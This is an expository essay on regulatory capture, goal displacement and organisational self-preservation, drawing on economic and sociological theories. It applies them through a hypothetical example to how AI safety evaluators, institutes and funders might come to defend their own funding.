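# Institutional Capture and Self-Preservation: How Organisations That Depend on Funding Come to Defend It

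## What capture and organisational self-preservation mean

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator or a rule comes to serve a regulated or otherwise organised group rather than the public. Organisational self-preservation occurs when an organisation protects its own existence, staff and income, sometimes at the expense of its founding purpose. Economists and political scientists developed the idea of capture for government agencies, such as the commissions that once oversaw American railways and airlines, while sociologists did much of the work on self-preservation. Both ideas apply to organisations that depend on money someone else can withdraw, including many charities, campaign groups and auditors, and many of the bodies that work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI).

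Suppose a small group tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. One donor supplies 80% of its budget and owns shares in the company whose models the group tests. A critic who learns this may call the group "captured", which could mean any of three things.

The critic may mean that the donor changes what the group does, for example by asking for a milder summary of the test results, which the director agrees to write. Or the critic may mean that the group has changed its own aims in order to survive. Without anyone asking, staff who worry about next year's salaries drop the slow tests that irritate the company and move into training courses, which are easier to fund. Or the critic may mean that the group lobbies for a law requiring every AI company to hire an outside tester, which would protect the group's income. Any one of these could happen without the others, and each requires different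 evidence. To show that the donor softened the summary, one has to know what the group would have written without the donor. To show that the group's aims changed, one needs a record of several years' work. Lobbying is usually public, but its motive is hard to establish because a tester who simply believes in testing would lobby for the same law.

### The vocabulary

Some terms describe outsiders changing an organisation's conduct. In movement capture, the counterpart of regulatory capture, funders use their money to change a campaigning organisation's agenda. In co-optation, an organisation includes outsiders in its decisions to win their support, and its policy shifts towards them. This might happen if the testing group gave its donor a seat on the board. In cultural capture, officials or evaluators adopt an industry's outlook through shared background, status or social ties, without payment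 or threat. The revolving door, the movement of staff between regulators or evaluators and the organisations they oversee, often contributes to this.

Resource dependence is the degree to which an organisation needs something that another party controls and that it cannot easily get elsewhere. The 80% share therefore does not fully measure dependence (sociologists have better measures), because a group with other willing donors can risk offending its patron. Dependence can lead to goal displacement, in which keeping the organisation going replaces the purpose it was founded for. This differs from goal succession, in which an organisation adopts a new purpose after the old one has been achieved or has failed, which may be a sensible use of experienced staff.

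Policy feedback occurs when a programme creates beneficiaries who then organise to defend it. If the legislature passed the testing law, the firms that earned their income from it would have good reason to oppose its repeal. One proposed remedy for auditors' dependence on the firms they audit is pooled payment, in which those firms pay into a common fund and someone else chooses and pays the auditor.

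### Corruption, lobbying and honest agreement

Scholars disagree about how broadly to define "capture". The economist Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 article *Regulatory Capture: A Review*, quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), applies the word to any process through which special interests affect state intervention, which would include most successful lobbying. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, use it much more narrowly, for cases where an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. They allow that other organised groups, such as labour unions, can do the same.

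Corruption ordinarily means that an official breaks a duty in return for a private reward. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that capture does not require corruption. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter suspect that buying influence outright is the exception in the United States and that unspoken bargains over campaign contributions or later jobs are more typical.

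Corruption can also occur where the case for capture is weak. There were documented cases of bribery and excessive gifts at the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw American offshore drilling until the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. Yet Wallach's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* summarises a chapter on the agency by Christopher Carrigan, who found a broad public consensus behind its preference for energy production. In Carrigan's account, the agency was following its mandate when it opened large areas of the Gulf of Mexico to drilling.

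Influence is harder to observe than lobbying. Cary Coglianese, in The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, defines influence as the difference between what a regulator did and what it would have done without the lobbying, and nobody can observe the latter. Even proven influence may do no harm. If a draft rule would cost far more than it is worth and the industry persuades the regulator to drop it, the public benefits too. Reiss (2014) objects to the label "capture", arguing that it stigmatises close relations between regulators and industry and so hides their benefits, such as the information firms contribute to rule-making.

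Both sides may also simply want the same thing. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission declined to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, and later scholars treated the decision as a textbook case of established stations shutting out competitors. According to Wallach, David Moss and Jonathan Decker went back to the record and found that engineers feared interference, manufacturers feared that existing radios would become obsolete, and amateurs did not want to lose frequencies. The broadcasters, the supposed captors, were divided, and some of them were the strongest supporters of expansion.

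### The standard of proof

Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

- give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could show to be wrong;
- show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the special interest;
- show that the interested group intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

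The first demand is the hardest to meet in principle. Carpenter and Moss mention two possible measures, the repeated decisions of democratic majorities and the cost-benefit calculations of welfare economics, but do not choose between them. Writing alone in ProMarket, Carpenter suggests a more workable benchmark, which is what the statute was meant to achieve. A private testing group has no statute, but an observer can usually compare its later conduct with its charter and published methods.

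People who allege capture most often skip the third demand. They show only that an industry had a motive or that it gained. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became US attorney general, wrote a letter advising a railway president not to seek the repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. Olney expected the new railway commission to grow more inclined to the railways' view as it aged. Scholars and senators have quoted the letter as proof of capture ever since. Carpenter and Moss reply that it proves only what one observer with a stake in the matter expected.

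Few accusations of capture could pass this test. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to American air routes until its abolition, probably comes closest, but even there they find industry intent and action hard to prove. Wallach suggests this may mean that no case indisputably meets the definition, and adds that some contributors to the volume do not keep to it. Carpenter and Moss accept that such a strict test may cause scholars to miss real cases, but they think false diagnoses are far more common now.

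Cultural capture is the hardest form of capture to reconcile with the requirement of intent. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, argues that American bank regulators before 2008 favoured positions held by people they saw as members of their own group, people of higher status, and people in their social circles. In one of his anecdotes, staff of the new consumer protection bureau visited a large financial company in 2010, and an executive introduced himself to a stranger he took for one of the visitors. The stranger replied, "No, I'm one of you," but worked for the company's regular bank regulator.

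Kwak does not claim to have proved his case. Plausible arguments for deregulation existed at the time, and a person's beliefs always have several possible causes. Carpenter and Moss would count the episode as capture only if the banks had deliberately cultivated the outlook for their own benefit and the public had been harmed. By the same rule, if the frightened staff of the invented testing group drop their hardest tests without any prompting from the donor, the group has suffered goal displacement rather than capture. Both leave the public with worse tests, but a ban on donor interference would prevent only the capture.

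### Strong and weak capture

In 1971, the economist George Stigler argued that industries acquire regulation for their own benefit. He concluded that the answer was usually less regulation. Carpenter and Moss think this follows only in extreme cases. They call capture strong when the public would be better off if the regulation were abolished, or if the agency and its policy were completely replaced. They call it weak when special interests reduce the value of regulation but the public still benefits from it.

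Moss and Carpenter express the difference in a simple inequality. Let B be the benefits of a regulation, K its ordinary costs, C the loss that capture causes, and η the smallest net benefit that would justify regulating. Capture is strong when

B − K − C < η

and weak otherwise. It follows that the strength of capture is not the same as its extent. Set η at zero and take a rule with benefits of 100 and costs of 20. An industry could destroy 60 units of its value and the capture would still be weak, because the public keeps 20. If the rule costs 95, a loss of only 10 makes the capture strong. (Carpenter's essay in ProMarket uses the words more loosely, with "strong" meaning that industry in effect writes the policy.)

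The right remedy depends on whether capture is strong or weak. Engstrom (2013) explains in *Corralling Capture* that strong capture points towards abolishing agencies or taking powers away from them, while weak capture points towards better design. Engstrom is sceptical of reforms that rest on claims of strong capture, and Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare. For the testing group, the question is whether its softened reports are better than none. They may well be if they still catch the worst faults, but they could be worse if officials relax because a tester has approved the model.

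Capture can also produce regulation or weaken it. Stigler worried about rules that keep new competitors out. Carpenter and Moss add corrosive capture, in which firms weaken rules or their enforcement to save money. They think this kind is now more common.

### Selection and influence

Suppose the testing group's reports consistently favour the company. The donor's money may have changed the group, which is influence, or the donor may have looked for a group that already thought the company's models were safe, which is selection. In either case, an outsider sees a funder and a grantee that share an opinion.

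Most accusations of capture stop at that observation, so they don't show which of the two has occurred. Scholarship has this problem as well as journalism. Carpenter and Moss (2013), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, note that several generations of studies have found agency decisions correlated with industry wishes, but few could rule out other causes, such as a real overlap between the industry's interest and the public's. Ruling out other causes is even harder when the alleged influence works through ideas. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, recalls that the hard part of his work was separating cultural capture from plain ideology. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), he wrote that he completely conceded the point to critics who asked how anyone could prove it. Engstrom remarks that this sort of capture begins to look like the marketplace of ideas,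 in which some ideas win.

Selection can do great damage without changing anyone's mind. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) discusses the example of drugs for irregular heartbeat. Bernard Lown, the Harvard cardiologist who proposed that suppressing irregular beats might prevent sudden death, warned that the drugs could be dangerous and that most patients needed no treatment. His group judged drugs by whether patients lived. Other researchers, including Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, measured only whether the irregular beats stopped, a test that took days or weeks instead of years.

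Drug companies funded the researchers who used the quicker method. When Winkle found that the drugs might have deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth, who held the same views before and after he worked with industry, published many papers and became influential. The quicker method became the field's default, even among researchers without industry money. A large randomised trial then showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. Holman and Bruner cite an estimate of tens of thousands of deaths, perhaps hundreds of thousands.

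Holman and Bruner built a simulation in which industry money cannot influence researchers' judgement, even unconsciously. Twenty researchers choose between a drug that truly succeeds 45% of the time and no treatment, which succeeds 50% of the time. They share their results and update their beliefs by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. Their methods differ, so the drug looks better to some than to others. Industry pays for extra trials by anyone whose method gives the drug a success rate above 48%. Newcomers learn their methods from existing researchers, and more of them adopt the methods of researchers who run more trials.

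Industry funding made the simulated community less likely to settle on the better option, and larger sums strengthened the effect. When all the researchers used equally accurate methods, industry had nobody to select and the effect disappeared. Holman and Bruner also found that independent funding can worsen the bias unless it comes with further restrictions, because a public funder that rewards productivity may reward the researchers whom industry made productive. The simulation shows that selection alone can bias a field, but not how often it does, and the heart-drug history is only one case.

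Dates help separate the two explanations. If the testing group published the same lenient method two years before the donor's first cheque, selection is the better explanation. If the group loosened its method after the grant, while similar groups without the money kept theirs, influence becomes more likely. The best evidence comes from changes in funding that neither side chose, such as a donor's unrelated bankruptcy. The two processes can also strengthen each other. Researchers who watched Winkle lose his contracts had a reason to avoid his questions, and if any did, selection had led to influence.

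### Four kinds of body in AI safety

*Law Proofing the Future* argues that technology companies are well placed to capture their regulators because the technology changes fast, the companies know more about it than officials do, and a few of them hold most of the resources. These are reasons to look for capture in AI, but they are not evidence of it. Four kinds of organisation matter most here, and money and staff move between them.

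AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train large models and sell access to them. They also employ safety researchers, test their own models before release and lobby governments on the rules that will apply to them. Some were founded with safety as a declared mission.

A third-party evaluator, such as METR or Apollo Research, is an organisation outside an AI company that tests the company's models or reviews its safety claims. An evaluator needs money from donors, governments or the companies themselves, and it needs access to models, which a company can refuse.

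A government AI institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, tests models and does research for the state, and advises ministers and officials. It may lack the power to make or enforce rules. Its budget depends on politicians, and much of its access to unreleased models may depend on AI companies' consent.

A grantmaking foundation gives money to research groups, evaluators and campaigners, usually from the fortune of one or a few donors. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a prominent example in AI safety. A foundation's staff choose which groups to support and whether to renew each grant, so a group that relies on one foundation has reason to care what those staff think.

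## Economic theories of capture and budget growth

Economists who study capture start from the cost of political action. They ask who gains enough from a policy to pay for its defence, and what officials get in return for supplying the policy. In related work, they ask how far officials can enlarge their own agency's budget. The original texts concern American industries and government departments, but much of the reasoning applies to any organisation whose income depends on a decision that others could reverse.

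### Who pays to defend a programme

Suppose a government programme costs $50 million a year. It takes 50 cents from each of 100 million taxpayers and pays $2.5 million to each of 20 organisations. A legislator proposes to abolish it, and a campaign costing $50,000 would save it for another year.

Any one of the 20 would gain by paying for the whole campaign, because it would spend $50,000 to keep $2.5 million. A taxpayer who paid for an equally large opposing campaign would spend $50,000 to save 50 cents. If all the taxpayers split the bill equally, each would pay a twentieth of a cent, but somebody would have to reach 100 million people and collect the money, and those who refused to pay would get the tax cut anyway. For most taxpayers, just learning that the programme exists would take more than 50 cents' worth of time.

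The economist Mancur Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, derived the general rule. A benefit is a collective good if a group cannot keep it from members who did not help to pay for it. Let V be the value of the good to the whole group, F the fraction of that value that goes to one member, and C the cost of obtaining the good. The member gains by paying the full cost alone when

F > C/V

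In the example, C/V is 0.1%. Each organisation receives 5% of the benefit, fifty times that threshold, while each taxpayer would receive one hundred-millionth of the saving. With 1,000 equal recipients instead of 20, each would receive $50,000 and would only break even by paying for the campaign. Even a campaign that might fail is worth paying for, for any one of the 20, if it raises the programme's chance of survival by more than two percentage points.

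Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member would gain by paying alone, and "latent" if it was so large that nobody would notice whether a particular member contributed. Even a privileged group tends to spend less than the amount that would benefit it most. If 20 organisations each receive 5% of the benefit from a campaign, each stops adding to it once another dollar brings the group less than $20, although the group would gain from any dollar that brought in more than $1. Each may also hold back, hoping another will pay. Where the shares are unequal, the member with the largest share tends to pay most of the cost.

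Olson argued that some large groups manage to organise because they either compel people to join or offer members something that outsiders cannot have, which he called a selective incentive. The American Medical Association, for example, helped doctors defend themselves against malpractice suits and published journals they needed. Its political power was a by-product of the membership it gained this way.

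Counts of American lobbies fit Olson's argument. He cites an official index from the late 1940s in which 825 of 1,247 organisations, excluding Indian tribes, represented business. Of 421 trade associations in the metal products industry, 153 had fewer than 20 members. Businesses also have more money than most groups, which could by itself explain the first figure. Olson thought a single industry could win a tariff at the expense of millions of consumers, but he did not conclude that business as a whole dominates politics. All businesses together form a latent group, and they had failed to stop progressive taxation or the growth of welfare legislation.

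The theory fits charities and campaigners less well. Olson admitted that it gave little insight into philanthropic lobbies, which speak for people other than their own supporters. Explaining every gift by the satisfaction it gives the donor would make the theory impossible to refute. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom notes that Olson's argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis", but in laboratory experiments many people contribute to a common fund when a purely selfish person would give nothing. A rich foundation that cares about the taxpayers' 50 cents can also spend the $50,000 on their behalf, although their campaign then depends on the foundation.

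### What industries buy and how they pay

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler asked what organised groups want from the state and what they give in return. One of his premises, which an essay in ProMarket traces to Olson, is that a compact group of producers can organise more easily than its customers can. He argued that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation for their own benefit, but he allowed for exceptions such as the heavy taxes on whiskey. The article became the standard reference for capture, although the phrase "regulatory capture" never appears in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

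An industry can ask the state for money, barriers against new competitors, measures that hamper substitutes or help complementary products, and fixed prices. Butter producers, for instance, would like the state to suppress margarine and encourage bread. Stigler expected politically powerful industries to prefer entry barriers over cash, because newcomers can claim a share of a subsidy. By his figures, American quotas on imported oil cost consumers at least $5 billion a year. The industry would have found half that sum in cash just as attractive, except that existing refiners would have had to share it with every new one. Other groups can use the same powers. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives the example of property owners who use regulation to block dense housing or a wind farm.

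In Stigler's account, political parties supply these favours in return for votes and resources, including campaign contributions, executives' work as fund-raisers, and jobs for party workers. Voters could punish the politicians, but they vote rarely and on many issues at once, and they have little reason to study policies that cost each of them a few dollars. A legislator who refuses ten industries their privileges therefore makes ten determined opponents and earns little gratitude from anyone else.

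Politics also limits what an industry can get from regulation. Small firms have votes, so they do better under regulation than their market share would suggest. In 1959 the US government gave the smallest oil refiners import quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, and the largest 3.8%. Regulation also brings hearings and delays that cost money, and it gives a say in the industry's affairs to outsiders, such as towns that want to keep an unprofitable railway line.

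Stigler's statistical tests gave his theory modest support. By the early 1930s, every American state limited the size and weight of trucks, which were taking short-distance freight from the railways. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them, where the average rail haul was longer (so that trucks threatened the railways less), and where the roads were better. These factors accounted for half of the variation in the limits on four-wheel trucks but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks, where the effect of road quality could easily have been chance. A public-spirited highway department would also have let heavier trucks onto better roads, so the railway result is the main evidence of capture.

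In his other main test, Stigler examined when states first licensed 11 occupations, from barbers to veterinarians. He expected states to license an occupation earlier if it had more members, and so more votes, and if its members lived in large cities, where they could organise more easily. Nine of the 22 estimated effects were statistically significant, all in the expected direction, but he conceded that the results were not robust. In *Theories of Economic Regulation*, Posner (1974) considered the economists' version of capture the most promising theory available but found significant weaknesses in its reasoning and evidence.

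Sam Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) examined how much an industry can gain from regulation. Peltzman assumed that a politician needs support from both producers and consumers. Suppose a product costs $20 to make, and consumers buy 100 − p units at a price of p dollars. A monopolist would charge $60, sell 40 units and make a profit of $1,600. If regulation cuts the price to $59, the profit falls by only $1 while consumers gain $40.50, so a politician who values consumers' support even slightly will make that cut. Each further $1 cut reduces the profit by more than the last, and the politician stops when another cut would lose more support among producers than it would gain among consumers.

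In Peltzman's model, the regulated price settles between the competitive price and the monopoly price, so no group takes all the gains. Peltzman also expected regulators to lean towards producers in slumps and consumers in booms. This refinement explains why a powerful industry sometimes loses, but it also makes the theory harder to refute, because almost any compromise fits it unless someone measures the strength of the two sides before the decision.

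### Bootleggers and Baptists

People other than producers and consumers also lobby. Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), recalls joining the US Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976 to review proposed regulations. He expected to teach the regulators some economics, but many of them already knew it. More surprisingly, people from the affected industries did not always oppose costly rules, and a few feared that the economists would succeed in removing them.

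Yandle explained this by analogy with laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support such laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers support them because they sell more when legal sellers are closed. The Baptists' campaign gives politicians a respectable public reason for the law, while the bootleggers, like other organised groups that profit from a policy, can offer them resources. The regulators are content because a simple, uniform rule is easy to administer.

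The firms and the campaigners need not persuade each other, or even meet, so a firm's profit from a rule does not show that the firm changed any campaigner's mind. The same caution applies to the claim that AI companies call for regulation to burden their rivals.

The design of a rule may be better evidence of commercial lobbying than the fact that the rule exists. If campaigners would accept any of several designs and the legislature picks the one that does most to keep out competitors, lobbying becomes a more plausible cause. Even then, the choice may have an innocent explanation. Yandle describes petrochemical plants that had to cut emissions by the same percentage at every stack, when a target for the whole plant would have achieved as much for less money. Regulators have their own reasons to like uniform rules, which are easier to enforce and leave them fewer decisions to get wrong.

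Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), called the theory "perhaps novel but crude". *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018) later refined it by applying it to several US administrations. It concludes that the alliance appears everywhere, but that the kind of moral argument that succeeds can vary greatly with the administration. If so, firms may have to find different allies after an election.

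### Programmes that create their own defenders

In Stigler's theory, an industry exists first and then seeks regulation. *When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson, 1993) reviewed research in which the policy came first and the organised group followed. *Policy Makes Politics* (Campbell) traces this idea, known as policy feedback, to E. E. Schattschneider's 1935 study of tariffs.

One of Pierson's examples comes from Theda Skocpol's history of American pensions for Civil War veterans. After Congress first made the pensions more generous, veterans organised to demand further improvements. A policy can also help a group recruit members. Swedish trade unions administered unemployment funds, which gave workers a private reason to join. In the United States, gaps in public health cover for the elderly allowed what is now AARP to attract members by selling them insurance. These are examples of Olson's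 selective incentives, created partly by government policy.

In the $50 million example, none of the 20 organisations had $2.5 million a year to lose before the programme began, and some may not have existed. After five years they have staff and offices that depend on the money. Because of this feedback, abolition would now meet opposition from people who had no part in creating the programme. The government may also come to need the organisations, because they employ the people who know how the programme works. Pierson notes that students of regulatory capture had found the same dependence on private information and skilled staff.

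*When Effect Becomes Cause* describes a second mechanism, in which policies give people information and cues that affect how they understand politics. For example, recipients may learn from a programme to regard its payments as theirs by right, even if they never join a lobby.

Policies can also create opponents. In the early 1970s, Congress passed regulatory statutes that covered many industries at once, and executives who had previously defended only their own trade found they had a common interest. According to David Vogel, whom Pierson quotes, this led them to form or revive organisations such as the Business Roundtable. Pierson did not claim to know which outcome was more common. The evidence consisted of individual examples, and nobody had yet designed research to show how often feedback occurs or under what conditions.

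### When protected industries lost their protection

Airlines and trucking, two of Stigler's main examples, lost much of their protection, contrary to what we would expect if industries acquire regulation and its beneficiaries defend it. The Civil Aeronautics Board had admitted no new trunk airline since its creation in 1938, and the number of federally licensed truckers had fallen for decades while the freight they carried grew greatly. Congress opened the air routes to competition in 1978 and loosened the controls on trucking in 1980, over the objections of most airlines and of the truckers' main association.

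Yandle replied that protection can lose its value to the people who once wanted it. Microwave and satellite technology gave telephone companies better opportunities outside the old monopoly than within it. Existing rules kept banks from paying depositors the high interest rates of the period. Higher fuel prices made it expensive for truckers to take the roundabout routes and empty return trips that regulations often required. In each case, some regulated firms had less reason to defend the rules, or had reason to want them gone.

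This account is plausible, but Yandle constructed it after the reforms, and a theory that can be fitted to every reform afterwards by citing a change in technology or prices has not predicted any of them. Peltzman returned to the question in 1989 and found that the economic theory offered a coherent explanation for most of the deregulated industries. Trucking was harder to explain, because licensed firms and their unionised drivers were still earning large gains from regulation when Congress acted. Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk, in *The Politics of Deregulation* (1985), gave more weight to ideas. In their account, economists had persuaded officials and politicians of both parties that the rules harmed consumers, and political leaders found the cause attractive.

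Yandle allowed for this explanation. He credited individual officials such as the economist Alfred Kahn, who chaired the Civil Aeronautics Board and favoured competition, with making "a very great difference". If he was right, officials do more than supply policy to the highest bidder. Deregulation shows that concentrated beneficiaries can lose to a diffuse public even when they have a great deal at stake, though the industries may still have captured their regulators earlier.

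### The budget-maximising bureau

Officials can also benefit from a programme. Olson mentions a case, described by the sociologist Max Weber, of an organisation that outlives its purpose because an official makes a living from it. William Niskanen's *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968) set out the first version of a formal model of such officials, which he expanded into a book in 1971.

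Niskanen's model has two main assumptions. The first is that the head of a bureau tries to obtain the largest possible total budget, because salary, reputation, power and patronage all grow with it. Niskanen thought this would hold even for officials who mainly wanted to serve the public, since they too need money to change anything. The second is that the bureau offers the legislature a whole programme for a single total budget, to accept or reject, instead of selling its services by the unit. Friedman explains in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets* that such an offer can work because officials know what each level of output would cost and the legislature does not, so they can exaggerate the cost of anything smaller than the programme they want.

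Suppose that Q units of a service bring the public a total benefit of

100Q − 0.5Q²

and that each unit costs 60. One more unit is worth about 100 − Q, so the efficient output is 40, where the extra benefit equals the extra cost. At that point the total benefit is 3,200 and the cost 2,400, which leaves a surplus of 800.

The legislature will accept any budget up to the total benefit. The officials therefore expand the programme until the benefit only just covers the cost:

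100Q − 0.5Q² = 60Q

This gives an output of 80 and a budget of 4,800, with no surplus. The last unit costs 60 and is worth about 20. An auditor would find no waste, because the bureau makes every unit as cheaply as possible. The loss comes from the second 40 units, which cost 800 more than they are worth and so cancel the surplus of 800 from the first 40.

Lower costs can make a bureau wasteful. If each unit costs 40, the bureau can expand output to 100, where the total benefit peaks at 5,000. Officials have no reason to produce more, since that would not increase their budget. The 100 units cost only 4,000, so officials spend the other 1,000 on things the programme does not require, and they have good reason to hide this from an auditor. Niskanen therefore expected new bureaus to watch their costs closely and older ones to care much less about them.

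Niskanen also argued that if a bureau leaves the public no surplus, its defenders will be the bureau itself and its specialised suppliers, who gain when a large programme raises the price of what they sell. According to its publisher's summary, his 1971 book concludes that most bureaus are too large and grow too fast. He suggested using competing bureaus and private firms instead.

### Slack, interesting work and autonomy

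The result depends heavily on the all-or-nothing offer. Miller and Moe, in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government* (1983), treated the legislature as a bargaining party and showed that budget-maximising officials need not overproduce. Suppose the bureau must quote a price per unit and the legislature then decides how many units to buy. At a price of p, the legislature buys 100 − p units, so the budget is p(100 − p). The bureau cannot quote less than its unit cost of 60, and the budget shrinks as the price rises above 60, so the officials quote 60 and the legislature buys the efficient 40 units. With a unit cost of 30, the same officials would quote 50 and sell 50 units, fewer than the efficient 70.

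The model also applies only partly to charities, because it assumes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. A grant-funded organisation can rarely make one to a foundation with many other applicants, unless it is the only group able to do the work.

Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger made a different objection in 1974. At an output of 80, the bureau spends its whole budget on production, so its head has nothing left for extra staff, comfortable offices or favourite projects. Migué and Bélanger argued that officials care about this slack, which is the budget minus the lowest cost of producing the output. In the example, officials who cared only about slack would produce 40 units and ask for 3,200, although production would need only 2,400. Output would be efficient, but the officials would keep the whole surplus of 800. Officials who wanted both slack and a large budget would choose an output between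 40 and 80.

| What officials seek, and how they bargain | Output | Budget | Necessary cost | Slack | Public's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest budget, all-or-nothing offer | 80 | 4,800 | 4,800 | 0 | 0 |
| Most slack, all-or-nothing offer | 40 | 3,200 | 2,400 | 800 | 0 |
| Largest budget, price quoted per unit | 40 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 | 800 |

Niskanen largely accepted the point. According to adambrown.info's *Niskanen Bureaucrats and politicians*, a summary of his 1975 article, he corrected his earlier claim about what bureaucrats maximise, replacing it with the discretionary budget. This changes the remedy, because cutting a bureau's output helps if the bureau produces too much but does harm if the output is right and the money goes on slack.

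Patrick Dunleavy, in *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991), doubted that senior officials care much about total budgets. A larger budget benefits everyone in the bureau, so an official who fights for it makes the effort but shares the gain, which is Olson's collective action problem. Many departments also pass most of their money on to other bodies or to the public. Dunleavy expected senior officials to seek interesting policy work in small, well-connected offices and to hand routine tasks to separate agencies, as British departments began to do on a large scale in 1988. A defender of Niskanen can answer that police forces and hospital services spend most of their budgets on their own staff and equipment, so their managers have more to gain from growth. Dunleavy's theory allows for this difference between types of agency.

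In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that agencies also value autonomy, meaning freedom from rivals and outside control. J. Edgar Hoover resisted giving the FBI responsibility for drug enforcement, although it would have brought more money and agents, because it threatened to expose the bureau to corruption. His resistance fits Niskanen's theory only if it protected a reputation that later brought the FBI larger budgets, as Niskanen's defenders might argue. Unless those budgets did follow, the same argument could explain any refusal of money.

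### Predictions that evidence could test

Each theory leads to expectations that differ from those of its rivals, at least in some circumstances.

| Theory | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Olson on group size | The same sum attracts more lobbying when it goes to fewer recipients, and large groups rely on private benefits or compulsion | Large groups lobby as effectively as small ones without either |
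| Stigler on acquired regulation | Well-organised industries obtain barriers to entry sooner, and prefer them to subsidies that newcomers could share | Regulation follows the size of the public harm, and the industry's organisation makes no further difference |
| Peltzman on balancing | Regulated prices lie between the competitive and monopoly levels, and favour producers more in slumps | Prices stay at one extreme, whatever the strength of the two sides |
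| Yandle on moral allies | Rules with moral and commercial support pass more often and last longer than rules with only one of them | Commercial support adds nothing to a moral campaign |
| Pierson on policy feedback | Beneficiaries organise more after a programme begins than before | They were just as well organised beforehand |
| Niskanen on budgets | Bureaus expand until extra output is worth less than it costs, most of all where they have no competitors | Output stays near the efficient level although the legislature cannot check costs |
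| Migué and Bélanger on slack | Bureaus spend more per unit than comparable suppliers, and extra money goes on staff and comforts | Extra money goes almost entirely on output |
| Dunleavy on interesting work | Senior officials give up large routine programmes and keep policy work | They fight to keep routine programmes that bring them little personal benefit |
| Wilson on autonomy | Agencies refuse well-funded tasks that bring rivals or outside control | They accept such tasks whenever the money is sufficient |

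Budget growth alone is a poor test of these theories, because a bureau may also grow when the public wants more of its service. An organisation led by budget-maximisers should accept money with unwelcome conditions, while one whose leaders value autonomy may refuse it, so responses to such offers distinguish the theories better. Counts of surviving agencies have a similar weakness to budget growth, since an agency may last because its beneficiaries defend it or because the public still needs it. Cases are more useful when the original need has plainly ended and the record shows who then spent money or effort to keep the organisation open.

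## Sociological theories of dependence and survival

In Niskanen's theory a bureau chief wants a larger budget, and in Stigler's an industry wants protection from competitors. Some organisations drift from their purpose even though nobody in them has either aim. Their staff may have taken lower salaries to work on the mission, and would resent any suggestion that they had abandoned it. Some sociological explanations of this drift concern the people inside the organisation, and others concern those who supply what it needs.

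### How means become ends

The oldest explanation is about livelihoods. *Oligarchy*, extracts from the sociologist Robert Michels's 1911 book *Political Parties*, describes the socialist parties and trade unions of Europe, especially the German Social Democratic Party. In the party's early days, its local agent kept his ordinary job and received at most a small, temporary payment. As the party grew, its work required legal knowledge, skill in public speaking and full-time attention, so salaried officials took over. Members could not easily replace them, and an official who had held a post for some time came to regard it as his own property.

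Michels reports what happened to the 141 students who attended the party's Berlin school for future officials in 1910–11. Of these, 52 already worked for the labour movement, 49 found jobs in it as soon as the course ended, and 40 went back to manual labour. Those who went back tended to be discontented with the party. If the organisation collapsed, a former metalworker employed in the party office might have to return to the factory. Such an official may believe in socialism as firmly as ever and still prefer cautious policies that keep the party legal and its funds safe. Michels expected this to make even the most revolutionary party conservative.

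Michels summed up his iron law of oligarchy as "Who says organization, says oligarchy," but the law has exceptions. *Union Democracy* (1956), by Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman, described an American printers' union in which organised parties competed for office and incumbents lost. Kim Voss and Rachel Sherman found in 2000 that some long-established American union branches had returned to radical tactics. Darcy Leach objected in 2005 that Michels never defined oligarchy clearly or specified what would refute his law. Rule by a few also doesn't imply loss of purpose, since a small ruling group may be the most devoted to the cause. An AI testing group with a director and a dozen staff has no mass membership to lose control of it, so only Michels's point about livelihoods applies.

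Robert Merton's explanation does not depend on staff fearing for their salaries. In *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957), which reprints an article from 1940, Merton starts from the fact that a large office works reliably only if its staff follow rules. To make sure that they do, the office encourages more devotion to the rules than the work strictly requires, much as an engineer designs a bridge to carry more than its expected load. Staff then transfer their devotion from the purpose to the rules themselves, and apply the rules even to cases that nobody foresaw when writing them.

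Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. American officials refused Balchen citizenship because the expedition had interrupted his five years of continuous residence in the United States. He had been away on a ship flying the American flag, as a valued member of an American expedition.

Pensions and promotion by seniority strengthen the habit by rewarding caution. But Merton thought it "much too facile" to blame resistance to change on vested interests alone, and suggested that pride of craft might matter more. Suppose the testing group spent three years writing 200 test questions. The staff are proud of them, and outsiders use the scores to compare models. Meanwhile, models that once only answered questions have begun to carry out long tasks on a computer, where the dangers are different. If the group keeps using the same questions,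 its staff can still sincerely say that they work on AI safety.

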